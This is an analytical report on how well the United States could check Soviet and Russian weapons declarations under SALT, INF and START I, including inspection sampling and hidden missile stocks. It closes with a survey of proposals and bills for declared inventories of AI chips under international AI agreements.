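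The 1978 report claimed its judgments were cautious because they left out lucky intelligence successes and Soviet blunders. But it assumed that the United States would have all the collection systems it was planning. Humphrey pointed out in 1980 that the United States had since lost its listening posts in Iran and Soviet spies had compromised two types of satellite. The loss of the listening posts mattered more for following missile tests than for counting silos.

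He also argued that measurement was too imprecise for the treaty. SALT II allowed new missiles to grow by only 5 percent in volume, while American estimates of existing volumes were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent. This objection is serious but not decisive, because analysts who overestimate every missile by 10 percent through the same error can still see that one is 5 percent larger than another, though they cannot if their errors vary from one picture to the next. Measurement also took longer than counting. By Humphrey's account, the Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in early 1973, and American analysts needed until early 1975 to estimate its size with enough confidence to question it.

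The agencies' past record gave the committee reason for caution. In the "missile gap" of around 1960, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. Later, the agencies underestimated how quickly it was deploying some weapons. The committee found that the agencies' estimates had improved since 1970 because of better equipment and analysis.

Humphrey claimed that the United States had nonetheless miscounted both ICBMs and SLBMs during SALT I, mostly by counting too few, and he blamed poor analysis. The committee's milder judgment deserves more weight, since the committee had reviewed the classified record and had less reason to want a harsh verdict. Humphrey's explanation is still possible, because analysts can misread a clear photograph.

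### Setting estimates beside declarations

The CIA released the 1972 estimate in 2022, with deletions. Its figures predate the SALT II baseline by six years, so differences between the two reflect changes in the force as well as any errors.

| Soviet weapons | US estimate, October 1, 1972 | Agreed figure, November 1, 1978 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,527 | 1,398 | −129 |
| SLBM launchers | 516 | 950 | +434 |
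| Heavy bombers | 195, including 50 tankers | 156 | −39 |
| Total | 2,238 | 2,504 | +266 |

The changes in missile launchers fit the trade of old launchers for new submarines under the 1972 agreement, but they don't show how accurate the earlier estimate was.

Comparing two figures from 1972 is more useful. The 1,618 Soviet ICBM launchers in the commentary on the Interim Agreement included those under construction, while the 1,527 in the October estimate were all operational. Adding the 60 new small silos and 25 new large ones that the agencies also reported in the missile fields brings the second figure to 1,612, six short of the first. Both figures are American, so their closeness shows that the agencies were consistent but not that they were right.

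Among individual locations, the best check is for Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine. In 1972 the agencies counted 120 operational SS-11 launchers there, and the 60 new small silos were at the same two places, for an apparent total of 180. The START data for 1990 list 130 SS-19s and 46 SS-24s there, for a total of 176. The difference is four silos, or about 2 percent, which is close for an estimate made without any Soviet list of bases. The Soviet Union may also have removed a few silos in the 18 years between the two figures.

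The 1972 estimate also helps explain why SALT II counted every launcher in these two areas as MIRVed. The agencies expected the new silos to hold, at first, a version of the SS-11 whose three warheads could not be aimed separately. But they thought a new missile might also go into them, so identical silos could have held different missiles.

Launcher totals can differ more because of definitions than because of photographic evidence. In 1980 Humphrey counted 2,060 American launchers and "well over 2,650" Soviet ones, a gap of at least 590. The June 1979 statements add up to 2,283 American and 2,504 Soviet launchers, a gap of 221. Humphrey probably included the Backfire bomber, which he considered intercontinental, and left out American bombers in storage. He could have reached his totals without disputing any figure in the SALT II data.

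A proper test would compare the American counts for November 1, 1978 and September 1, 1990 with the Soviet declarations, base by base where possible. No such comparison appears to be public. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its principal findings but kept the full report classified. The executive branch gave Congress a top-secret history of each compliance question up to July 1979, including the intelligence that prompted it, but the published hearing contains only a general account. For START I, the coordinates and site diagrams that outsiders would need are not public either.

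### The rail spurs at Bershet'

Under SALT I, the president chose which compliance questions to raise with the other side in the Standing Consultative Commission, after an interagency committee reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. The Commission met at least twice a year, and the two commissioners could write to each other between sessions. In early 1975 the United States asked for a special session on compliance, where it raised such questions for the first time.

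Under START I, the parties could settle differences in the treaty's own commission, as in the case of Bershet', a garrison for rail-mobile missiles near Perm. The site diagram omitted some rail spurs north of the garrison's entrance that connected to the main rail line. The United States asked about them because a missile train might have used them.

On December 12, 1995, the United States and Russia issued a coordinated statement, which the US State Department later published. In it, they recorded their understanding that nobody would use the rail spurs to base, store or maintain missiles or equipment declared for the garrison. On that basis, the United States had no further questions. The statement doesn't say how the Americans had learned of the spurs. A satellite could have photographed them, but inspectors could also visit the garrison.

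This was a "seen and undeclared" difference, although it concerned tracks and not launchers. The statement gave the United States a rule to check later pictures against, but didn't require Russia to draw the spurs on the diagram. A missile train parked on one of the spurs would have broken the understanding, but an empty track or an ordinary freight train would not. Because the missile cars could look like ordinary ones from above, a photograph alone might not have shown which kind of train it was.

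The same session dealt with an American diagram that had left a launcher at the Vandenberg test range in California outside the area open to inspectors. The United States supplied a new diagram that put the launcher inside that area. By May 1996, the Americans had no objections to the diagrams of Bershet's separate silo base and of the bomber bases at Engels and Ukrainka, and they had evidently been reviewing the diagrams one at a time.

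In December 1995 the United States noted that inspectors could visit a building left off a facility's diagram because it was not intended for missiles, as long as it was inside the facility's boundary.

### Anchoring

A declaration may influence the analysts who check it. People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have already heard, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An analyst who knows that a base has 50 declared silos may stop searching after finding 50, or dismiss a doubtful shape nearby as a storage bunker. There seems to be no public evidence on whether this happened under SALT or START, but the risk is enough to justify making the independent estimate before reading the declaration.

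This precaution works fully only once, because analysts know the baseline when they check later updates. For those updates, a government could have one team work with the declaration and another count from new photographs without seeing the declaration. In 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended a similar approach to Soviet weapons development, a periodic "competitive analysis" by experts with different views. The method would also suit counting.

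Under SALT, American figures may have shaped the Soviet ones. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) records a conference at which Anatoly Dobrynin, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, said that "all the numbers were American." He said Soviet negotiators always waited for the Americans to offer numbers, and sometimes added or subtracted a little.

If Dobrynin was right, the closeness of the Soviet total of 2,504 to Warnke's estimate of about 2,500 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Soviet side might have accepted an American count, including any mistakes in it. But he was exaggerating, since the Soviet side had offered its own figure of 48 submarines in 1972. He also said he had known little about the actual military situation. The Soviet military knew how many silos it had, and a government that signed a figure it knew to be wrong would have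 risked being caught later. His account is still a good reason for each side to write down its figures before hearing the other's.

### What a question gives away

When one government asks another about a hidden silo, it reveals that it has found the silo. The other side can then work out which satellite passed overhead, or what was wrong with its camouflage, and hide the next silo better. A government that has hidden five silos and is asked about only three may also conclude that the other two have not been found.

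Graybeal, who had worked for the CIA for fourteen years before joining the arms control agency, took this danger seriously. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating. A senior intelligence officer sat with the American delegation to advise on protecting sources. He considered missile telemetry especially dangerous to discuss, because the Americans might have to reveal which radio channels they needed.

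Yet he knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had kept the United States from raising a compliance question and defending its position. He mentioned that the Americans had pursued a dispute about the radar of the Soviet SA-5 air defense system without revealing how they knew about it. If the matter was serious enough, they could show the photographs, as they had during the Cuban missile crisis.

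Graybeal's evidence is incomplete, however, because he could not have known about questions that never reached his delegation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that some intelligence on possible Soviet violations of SALT I did not reach the executive branch officials who needed it for a time.

A detailed declaration lets a government ask questions while revealing less about its own satellite photographs. At Bershet', the Americans could ask why a Russian diagram omitted certain tracks. Inspectors also had access to the garrison, so the question did not reveal whether the Americans had seen the tracks in satellite images. A question about a silo at an undeclared site that no inspector had visited would have revealed much more.

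## Stored missiles and hidden sites: where imagery fell short

Silos and submarines are hard to hide, but a missile stored outside them can be kept in a shed. The canister of the SS-24 measures about 19 by 2.7 meters, so fifty of them side by side would need about 2,600 square meters, a little over a third of a soccer field. One ordinary warehouse could hold them all, and satellite images of the building would not show whether they were inside.

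Storing missiles together also makes them harder to detect. Analysts have five chances to find a silo if a government hides five in different places, but only one chance to find fifty missiles kept in a single building, and adding another fifty there would hardly improve their odds.

Mobile launchers are somewhat easier to count than stored missiles, because they need bases. The Soviet SS-20, a truck-mobile missile with three warheads, could reach Western Europe but not the continental United States. According to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), which contains the declared data of the INF Treaty, the SS-20 base at Postavy in Soviet Belarus had nine missiles, nine launchers and nine fixed structures to house the launchers. A satellite could count the structures on any clear day, but it could not show how many held a launcher when the roofs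 were closed. The launchers could also drive out into a deployment area, whose four declared corner points enclose roughly 1,500 square kilometers, about the area of Greater London.

Satellites could not see launchers under closed shelter roofs, so START I let each side ask the other to open the roofs and display its road-mobile launchers. This helped only at declared bases.

The treaty limited the number of spare, or non-deployed, missiles for mobile launchers but, according to the American legal commentary *START I*, set no numerical limit on those for silos and submarines. The distinction makes sense, because a spare silo missile is of little use without an empty silo, and satellites can count silos, while a crew can load a spare mobile missile onto a truck that has already fired one. But the spare missiles that the treaty limited were also the easiest to hide.

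### How many SS-20s?

The INF Treaty, which President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, is the best-documented test of what the United States knew about stored missiles. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, so both governments had to declare all such missiles, including those in storage, and destroy them under inspection.

Shortly before the signing, the House Intelligence Committee reported the results of a three-year study, which found gaps in American surveillance, including in monitoring the large inventories of undeployed missiles that the treaty would cover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns*. In mid-November, the American demand for more detailed Soviet data was still one of 29 open points, by one American official's count (Los Angeles Times (1987)). Soviet negotiators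 handed over the missing figures less than a week before the summit, as The Harvard Crimson's *Soviets Hand Over Data To Clear Summit Snag* reported.

American and Soviet figures for launchers were fairly close. In 1985 H. Allen Holmes of the State Department said the United States counted 441 SS-20 launchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts*. The entries for the 48 SS-20 bases in the Soviet declaration add up to 405 launchers, with nine at each of 39 bases and six at each of the other nine. American analysts would have counted 36 more if they had assumed nine launchers at every base and included one extra base. The match may be a coincidence, since two years separate the figures.

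The estimates for missiles were much further apart.

| Figure | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| CIA and State Department intelligence bureau, 1987 | 550–600 |
| The same two agencies, after seeing the Soviet figure | 700 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, early 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1,000–1,200 |
| Soviet declaration for November 1, 1987 | 650 |
| Missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed by May 1991 | 654 |

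The American estimates come from a February 1988 New York City Tribune article that relied on unnamed sources and portrayed the treaty unfavorably. A clipping is in the CIA's declassified file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). The exact numbers should therefore be treated with some caution, but a Christian Science Monitor article in the same file confirms that the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was higher than the CIA's.

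The agencies disagreed mainly about how many missiles went with each launcher. According to the Tribune, the Pentagon assumed at least one reload per launcher. With 441 launchers, that makes 882 missiles in the field, and adding 200 to 300 in storage gives the Defense Intelligence Agency's range. Some in the agency had evidence for five missiles per launcher, which would make about 2,200. The Soviets declared exactly one missile per launcher at the bases, or 405 in total, and another 245 elsewhere. Satellites could count the launchers, but that count was only a starting point for estimating the number of missiles.

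The number of missiles destroyed shows that the first CIA and State Department estimate was at least 54 too low. The two agencies then raised it to 700. Anchoring may have influenced them, but they also had a good reason to raise it, because a government gains nothing by declaring missiles that it doesn't have and would have to destroy.

The high estimates are harder to disprove, because watching the Soviet Union destroy 654 missiles could not show that it had no others. The Tribune reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci asked the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Leonard Perroots, to lower his figure, and that Perroots refused because no new intelligence cast doubt on it. His refusal was reasonable, since his estimate was supposed to test the Soviet declaration.

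Later evidence makes his figure look much too high. In March 1993, after the Soviet Union had broken up, the American government sent Congress a report on Soviet treaty violations. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) reproduces its findings on the INF Treaty. The only SS-20s the government reported at undeclared locations were some missiles and launchers that had briefly stood outside the boundaries of two sites for destroying them. If the agency had been right, 350 to 550 undeclared missiles would have needed guards, storage and transport in a country that was falling apart and had a much freer press than before. Someone would probably have mentioned them.

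The four extra missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed probably reflect changes after November 1987 or corrections to the data. Soviet officials corrected several errors in the summer of 1988.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The shorter-range SS-23 was a much smaller program, but the Soviet data on it left out far more. The declaration lists 926 shorter-range missiles and 726 second stages. Only one of the two types, the SS-12, had a second stage, so the figures imply about 200 SS-23s. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239. Either new production before the treaty entered into force in June 1988 or the corrections made that summer, or both, could explain the increase.

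But another 72 SS-23s were in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Adding them to the 239 makes 311, so about 23 percent of the known SS-23s were missing from the Soviet data. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its missiles.

The Soviet declaration was false if the Soviet Union still owned the missiles on November 1, 1987, the date its figures covered, but it could have been correct if the missiles had already been transferred. The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and none of the three countries was a party. The Soviet Union said that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty entered into force. But the American government read the treaty as banning transfers from the signing onward, which would make a transfer in early 1988 a violation even though the treaty was not yet in force.

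In September 1991 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet Union had run an undisclosed program of cooperation with its allies and had negotiated in bad faith. It also found a probable violation of the treaty's elimination rules, because the Soviet Union had not followed the required procedures for eliminating the missiles' reentry vehicles. "Probable" seems right, because ownership was ambiguous.

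The United States was partly responsible for the ambiguity. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1992 report on START, which Hafemeister quotes, American negotiators had not asked about such programs, partly because they didn't want to discuss the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and operated jointly with the United States. If they had asked directly, the Soviets might have disclosed the 72 missiles, or at least made a denial that could later be shown to be false.

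### Confidence in the START figures

The Senate could draw on experience with the INF Treaty when it considered START I in 1992. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) summarizes a classified study of more than 160 pages. The committee's staff had read the National Intelligence Estimate on the subject and several hundred other documents.

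| What the United States had to monitor | Assessment in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Number of deployed silo missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers | "Virtual certainty" under current practices |
| Number of deployed rail- and truck-mobile missiles | Adequate |
| Number of warheads the treaty attributed to each missile | High confidence |
| Conversion and elimination of missiles, launchers and bombers | High confidence |
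| Number of warheads actually on some missiles | Less than high confidence |
| Range, arming and number of cruise missiles on bombers | Relatively low confidence |
| Number of non-deployed mobile missiles | "Questionable" |

The assessment for silos, submarines and bombers is stronger than anything the committee published about SALT II in 1979. The assessment for non-deployed mobile missiles is weak, even though START required the Soviet Union to declare them by location.

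Robert Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 30, 1992, that his agencies could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet total for non-deployed missiles. He said some undeclared missiles might be at unidentified facilities. He judged that the Soviets had not run a large program to store "several hundred or more", but this did not rule out a hidden stock of a hundred.

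Gates acknowledged that the agencies also could not tell whether each downloaded SS-N-18, a submarine-launched missile, carried only three warheads.

The committee said that even the good ratings depended partly on conditions in the former Soviet Union. Economic decline had made a large secret program difficult, and parts of the supply chain now crossed international borders. If the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive, the committee wrote, the same gaps in monitoring would have worried it much more.

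### What inspectors could add

START I provided for twelve forms of inspection and for permanent monitoring at certain missile plants, as the chief American negotiator, Linton Brooks, said at the last session of the talks. The session is on record in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991). The provisions most useful for checking declared data were these:

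| Provision | What it let the other side check |
|---|---|
| Exhibitions | Dimensions and visible features of each type and variant of missile, and of bombers |
| Baseline data inspections | First declared figures for each facility, by counting on the ground |
| Data update inspections, up to 15 a year | Later figures at facilities the inspectors chose |
| Warhead inspections, up to 10 a year | Whether a missile carried more warheads than it counted as carrying |
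| Suspect-site inspections | Whether certain listed facilities were secretly producing mobile missiles |
| Continuous monitoring | Missiles leaving the final assembly plants for mobile ICBMs |

Inspectors could enter a building on the site diagram and count the missiles inside, which satellites could not do. At the exhibitions, they could measure one missile of each type and compare its dimensions with the declared ones, which helped them identify the same type elsewhere.

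In early 1988, Carlucci said that a START treaty would have to let American inspectors visit any suspect Soviet missile site, according to the Christian Science Monitor. Despite the name, the final treaty allowed "suspect-site inspections" only at facilities listed in the START memorandum, and the two sides agreed to exclude any part of a facility that produced solid rocket motors.

For any other place, a government could ask for a "special access visit". The other side could take time to prepare the site, negotiate what the visitors would see, offer another way to settle the question, or refuse. The United States wanted this flexibility for itself. When the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked about a request to visit a private company with no defense contracts, the administration replied that the company would have to agree.

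Plant monitoring began under the INF Treaty, with American inspectors at the gates of the Votkinsk factory in Russia and Soviet inspectors at a plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled SS-20s and went on to produce ICBMs that the treaty allowed. The Americans used an X-ray system, Cargoscan, to examine missiles leaving the factory. The Soviets refused to allow its use for ten days in March 1990 because they objected to the American procedures, which the United States then changed.

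Monitors at the gate could count every missile that left the plant, and so check the production figure in the stock identity, but they could not tell whether another plant was assembling missiles in secret. The United States had also proposed monitoring the factories that made solid rocket motors and accounting for every motor. A secret assembly plant would still have needed motors, so if a motor plant shipped enough for 40 missiles and only 34 missiles left the declared assembly plant, six sets of motors would be unexplained. The Soviets resisted, and the United States dropped the proposal in return for concessions on its B-1 and B-2 bombers.

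Brooks admitted to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that, compared with the earlier American proposal, the final treaty gave less confidence that nobody was building or storing extra mobile missiles at undeclared sites. The committee declined to judge whether the trade was worthwhile. Losing motor accounting was a serious loss for checking declared stocks, because it was the only proposed measure that could have revealed a hidden assembly plant without anyone having to find it.

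Baseline inspections took place in 1995, after START I had entered into force. No public record seems to compare the inspectors' counts with the declared figures base by base. The published documents of that year show only minor discrepancies, such as a dummy Poseidon missing from the American list of display missiles and a Vandenberg launcher outside the area open to inspection. None involved a hidden stock of usable missiles. This is modest evidence that the declarations were accurate, but the parties kept much of what they told each other confidential.

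### What a sample of sites can find

After the baseline, 15 data update inspections a year could not cover every facility. Suppose a country declares N sites, d of the entries are false, and inspectors visit n sites at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose the sites, and C(N − d, n) of them miss every false entry. The chance of visiting at least one site with a false entry is therefore:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

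If three of 60 declared sites are false entries and inspectors visit 15 sites chosen at random, 45 sites go unvisited. The chance that all three false entries are among those 45 is 45/60 × 44/59 × 43/58, or about 41 percent, so inspectors have about a 59 percent chance of visiting at least one. That chance depends heavily on how many entries are false.

| False entries among 60 sites | After one year | After two years |
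|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 44% |
| 3 | 59% | 83% |
| 6 | 84% | 97% |

The two-year figures assume that inspectors draw a new random sample each year and that the same entries stay false. Inspectors would need 38 inspections in a single year to have a 95 percent chance of visiting at least one of three false entries.

The formula also depends on inspectors recognizing a false entry when they see it. The owner might move surplus missiles out before inspectors arrived, which is why it had to stop removing missiles from a site once the other side had named that site for inspection. But inspectors had no reason to choose sites at random. If satellite pictures showed unusual traffic at one depot, they could go there first, and would have a better chance of finding a false entry than the formula gives.

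The same reasoning applies to warhead inspections. If one missile in ten in a large force carried too many warheads, and inspectors examined one missile on each visit, ten random inspections would have a 65 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile, and thirty inspections over three years would have a 96 percent chance. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was therefore right to say that these inspections would help the United States judge "over time" whether silo missiles carried extra warheads.

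However, inspections of declared sites cannot find an undeclared one. Suppose all 60 entries are correct and there are 50 missiles at a 61st site that isn't on the list. Then d is zero, so the two numbers in the fraction are equal and P is zero for any n. Inspectors could visit all 60 sites every week and still miss the missiles. Finding the 61st site takes a satellite picture, an intercepted message, a defector or a public announcement, as with the SS-23s.

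### Settling disputes in the commission

The parties took their questions about START I to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which could not impose a decision. When one side raised a question, the other explained or changed what it was doing. If they agreed, they recorded the result in a statement or an amendment to the data, as they did for the rail spurs at Bershet'. A party that was still dissatisfied could keep raising the matter, complain publicly or, in the extreme case, leave the treaty.

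The negotiators also left some questions for the commission to settle. They had not agreed on how to confirm the launch weight of a new missile type, for instance, so they promised to work out a procedure there and not to obstruct agreement. If either side began making missile stages whose solid fuel could be removed without destroying the motor, it had to report this at the commission's next session, and the parties would then decide whether they needed new rules for destroying such missiles.

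In 1992 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expected some disputes over the wording of START I. The treaty limited concealment but exempted "cover or concealment practices" at ICBM bases without defining "cover" or "concealment". It also did not specify how releasing a decoy in a flight test differed from simulating the release of a warhead, although a simulated release could raise the number of warheads attributed to that type of missile.

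The corresponding body under the INF Treaty, the Special Verification Commission, worked well for settling disputes over specific practices. The Soviets had notified the United States of nearly 200 journeys in which missiles traveled on their launchers, which the treaty allowed only at repair and elimination facilities. After discussions in the commission, they changed the practice. They also disputed whether they had to report movements of training launchers, but eventually agreed to report them.

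In both disputes, the two sides knew that the acts had taken place. A commission is much less useful when one side denies that something exists. If the United States had asked about 300 hidden SS-20s and the Soviet delegation had said there were none, discussion alone would not have settled the question. The SS-23 case was still unresolved in 1993, although by then everyone knew where the missiles were. Germany and the Czech and Slovak governments had said they would destroy theirs, while Bulgaria had made conflicting statements.

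### Did a small hidden stock matter?

American officials did not claim they could find every missile. Paul Nitze, who had led the early INF negotiations, told the National Press Club in December 1987 that the Soviets might be able to hide some. He said that only inspections anywhere, at any time and without a right of refusal would offer hope of a guarantee, and that the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors such access to its own territory.

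Nitze still thought the treaty was verifiable. By his standard, the United States had to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side any benefit. If the Soviets kept some SS-20s, he argued, they could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being noticed. Carlucci and his predecessor, Caspar Weinberger, made much the same argument to the Senate. Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent there, was not persuaded. He charged that the Soviets were hiding between 165 and 300 SS-20s, which at three warheads each could carry up to 900 warheads.

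Nitze's argument works for a treaty that bans a missile, because a single test flight would violate the treaty. It is much weaker for START I, which allowed the Soviet Union to keep hundreds of mobile ICBMs. A hidden SS-25 would have been the same as a declared one, so the Soviet Union could have trained crews and tested missiles legally. Nitze himself said that START would need more extensive production monitoring because it limited weapons rather than banning them.

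The Joint Staff told the Senate in 1992 that the intelligence agencies' cheating scenarios would bring little military benefit, but the Joint Chiefs declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant. The committee would have preferred them to specify significant types and levels of cheating in advance, preferably before seeing the scenarios. The committee was right to object, because nobody can test a claim that violations are too small to matter without a threshold.

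The importance of a hidden stock of missiles depends heavily on the type of missile and the size of the permitted force. A rough calculation can start from a stock of 100, which Gates's assurance didn't rule out, and an owner with enough launchers for them.

| Hidden missiles | Warheads | Share of START I limit (6,000) | Share of New START limit (1,550) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 SS-25s | 100 | 1.7% | 6.5% |
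| 100 SS-24s | 1,000 | 17% | 65% |

A hundred hidden single-warhead missiles would hardly have changed the balance under a limit of 6,000 warheads, so the Joint Staff's view is reasonable in that case. It is less convincing for ten-warhead missiles, and the same hidden stock would matter more as the limit fell.

Critics, and the committee itself, also argued that a government may cheat without a sensible military reason. The committee had a recent example in the Soviet biological weapons program, which Russia might still have been running. It feared the program showed that the military could also conceal a START violation, with or without civilian leaders' approval. In the 1992 hearings, Secretary of State James Baker added to Nitze's standard that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Such patterns can reveal something about a government's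 intentions even when the weapons involved make little difference.

Hafemeister, who worked on these treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attributes the six INF violations in the 1993 report mostly to Soviet sloppiness. He points out that under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, which could carry 3,154 warheads. Compared with that gain, the 72 SS-23s were a small loss to the United States. But this comparison includes only the known violations.

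Opponents later made a similar criticism of New START, which dropped the continuous monitoring of mobile missile production. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* treats detecting a covert nuclear force as one of the main problems of verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* suggests that, with the Cold War over, the two countries might have more confidence in each other's intention to comply. The Senate committee had relied on much the same judgment in 1992, which depended little on the quality of American satellites.

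## Declared inventories of AI chips

Researchers who want governments to agree on limits to artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly taken START I as a model. Many propose that states declare their AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Developers train the largest models on thousands of these chips at once, often for months. Software is easy to copy or hide, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and install, so they are the part of AI development most like missiles. The usual standard for comparing chips is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia.

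No government is publicly known to give another a list of its AI chips. Such inventories exist mainly as proposals in research papers and, in a weaker form, in bills before the US Congress.

### Law and bills

The United States came closest to a domestic register in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report the location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired or possessed. At first, this applied to clusters in a single data center that could perform 10^20 operations per second. The order did not cover smaller clusters or chips in storage, and the reports went only to the American government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

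No American law since then appears to require companies in general to tell the government how many AI chips they hold. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules have made developers report what their AI systems can do, which is different from reporting hardware.

Export controls can give the government some information about chips that leave the country. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included reporting safeguards for exported chips. In May 2025 the department told its officials not to enforce the new requirements, and on March 13, 2026 the government withdrew an unpublished draft of a replacement, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement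 within the administration.

The bill that comes closest to requiring an inventory is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination as one such mechanism. But Commerce could choose another, such as a signal from the chip that confirms its location, so the bill might never produce an inventory. Commerce would also have to write rules for reporting unapproved movements and changes of user.

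Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company can move chips before an audit if it knows when the auditors are coming. This objection is sound, and START I addressed the same problem by freezing removals from a site once it was named for inspection.

In mid-November 2026, Congress was still considering the bill for the annual defense authorization act, whose final text was due in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company, a member of the association, could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An inventory at the buyer's site would not depend on this dispute, because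 counting chips requires no new technology.

Two other bills would produce different information. One would require licenses for exports of certain chips, and the same House committee advanced it by 42 votes to 2 (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The licenses would show where exporters meant to send the chips. The other, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports, which might reveal where some chips went. It has passed the Senate but still needs a House vote, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

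### What the proposals would list

The modern proposals go back to two papers from early 2023. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) described a system for checking that nobody trains a prohibited model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, so they would need to know which chips exist and who owns them. Shavit therefore proposed a "chip-owner directory" that would link each chip's unique number to its owner and record later sales and damage.

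*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system in which states would declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and inspectors could check those declarations with methods from nuclear arms control. Baker meant this to show that verification was possible, not to recommend a policy.

The most detailed recent draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites START I's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams as a precedent. The proposed register would cover every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two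 servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but three such servers in the same building would not.

Other proposals would record different information about chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have manufacturers report what they make and sell. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes creating a registry of the most advanced chips, then requiring suppliers to document who has custody of each one. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes registries of what chips are being used for.

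| Proposal | What it would list |
|---|---|
| Shavit | Each chip's unique number and its owner |
| Baker | Existence, location, specifications and unique number of each chip, and the machines that make chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, quantity, network connections and, where available, unique numbers of chips in covered clusters |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Production volumes, specifications and sales |
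| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Unique numbers of the most advanced chips, and their custody |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Main uses of the chips in a data center, such as which model they train or run |

Some work on verification focuses less on inventories. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organization RAND, distinguishes checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. An inventory helps with the second task because inspectors can ask what each known chip was doing, but it can't rule out a hidden data center. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how states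 could verify five families of possible agreements.

Of these ideas, the ones closest to practical use concern exports. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for ways to check where chips are, who has them and what they are used for that the United States could introduce in about a year. They suggest the same checks could later help monitor international agreements.

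### Designing an entry

Chip registers could easily adopt a common date for all figures, as START I did, and they need it more than missile declarations did. Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to submit its register, but their draft does not set a single day that all the figures must describe. If a seller's country counts its chips on day 20, the seller ships 5,000 of them abroad on day 60, and the buyer's country counts on day 100, both registers will include those 5,000 chips. If the buyer's country counts on day 20 and the seller's on day 100, neither register will include them.

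The date should also be recent. The START data were eleven months old when the treaty was signed, which did little harm because missile forces changed slowly. If a country's stock of chips doubled every year, figures of that age would include only a little over half of its chips.

The declared unit has to be something a stock clerk can count, and the best candidate is the packaged chip with its own serial number. Nvidia sells chips in servers of eight and racks of 72, so 10,000 "units" could mean 10,000, 80,000 or 720,000 chips. Some newer packages contain two pieces of silicon, and a poorly worded rule would lead to counting those packages twice.

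A register could attribute a fixed computing value to each type of chip, as START I attributed warheads to missiles. The draft by Scher and colleagues expresses it in H100-equivalents:

value = (trillions of operations per second × bits in each number) ÷ 15,824

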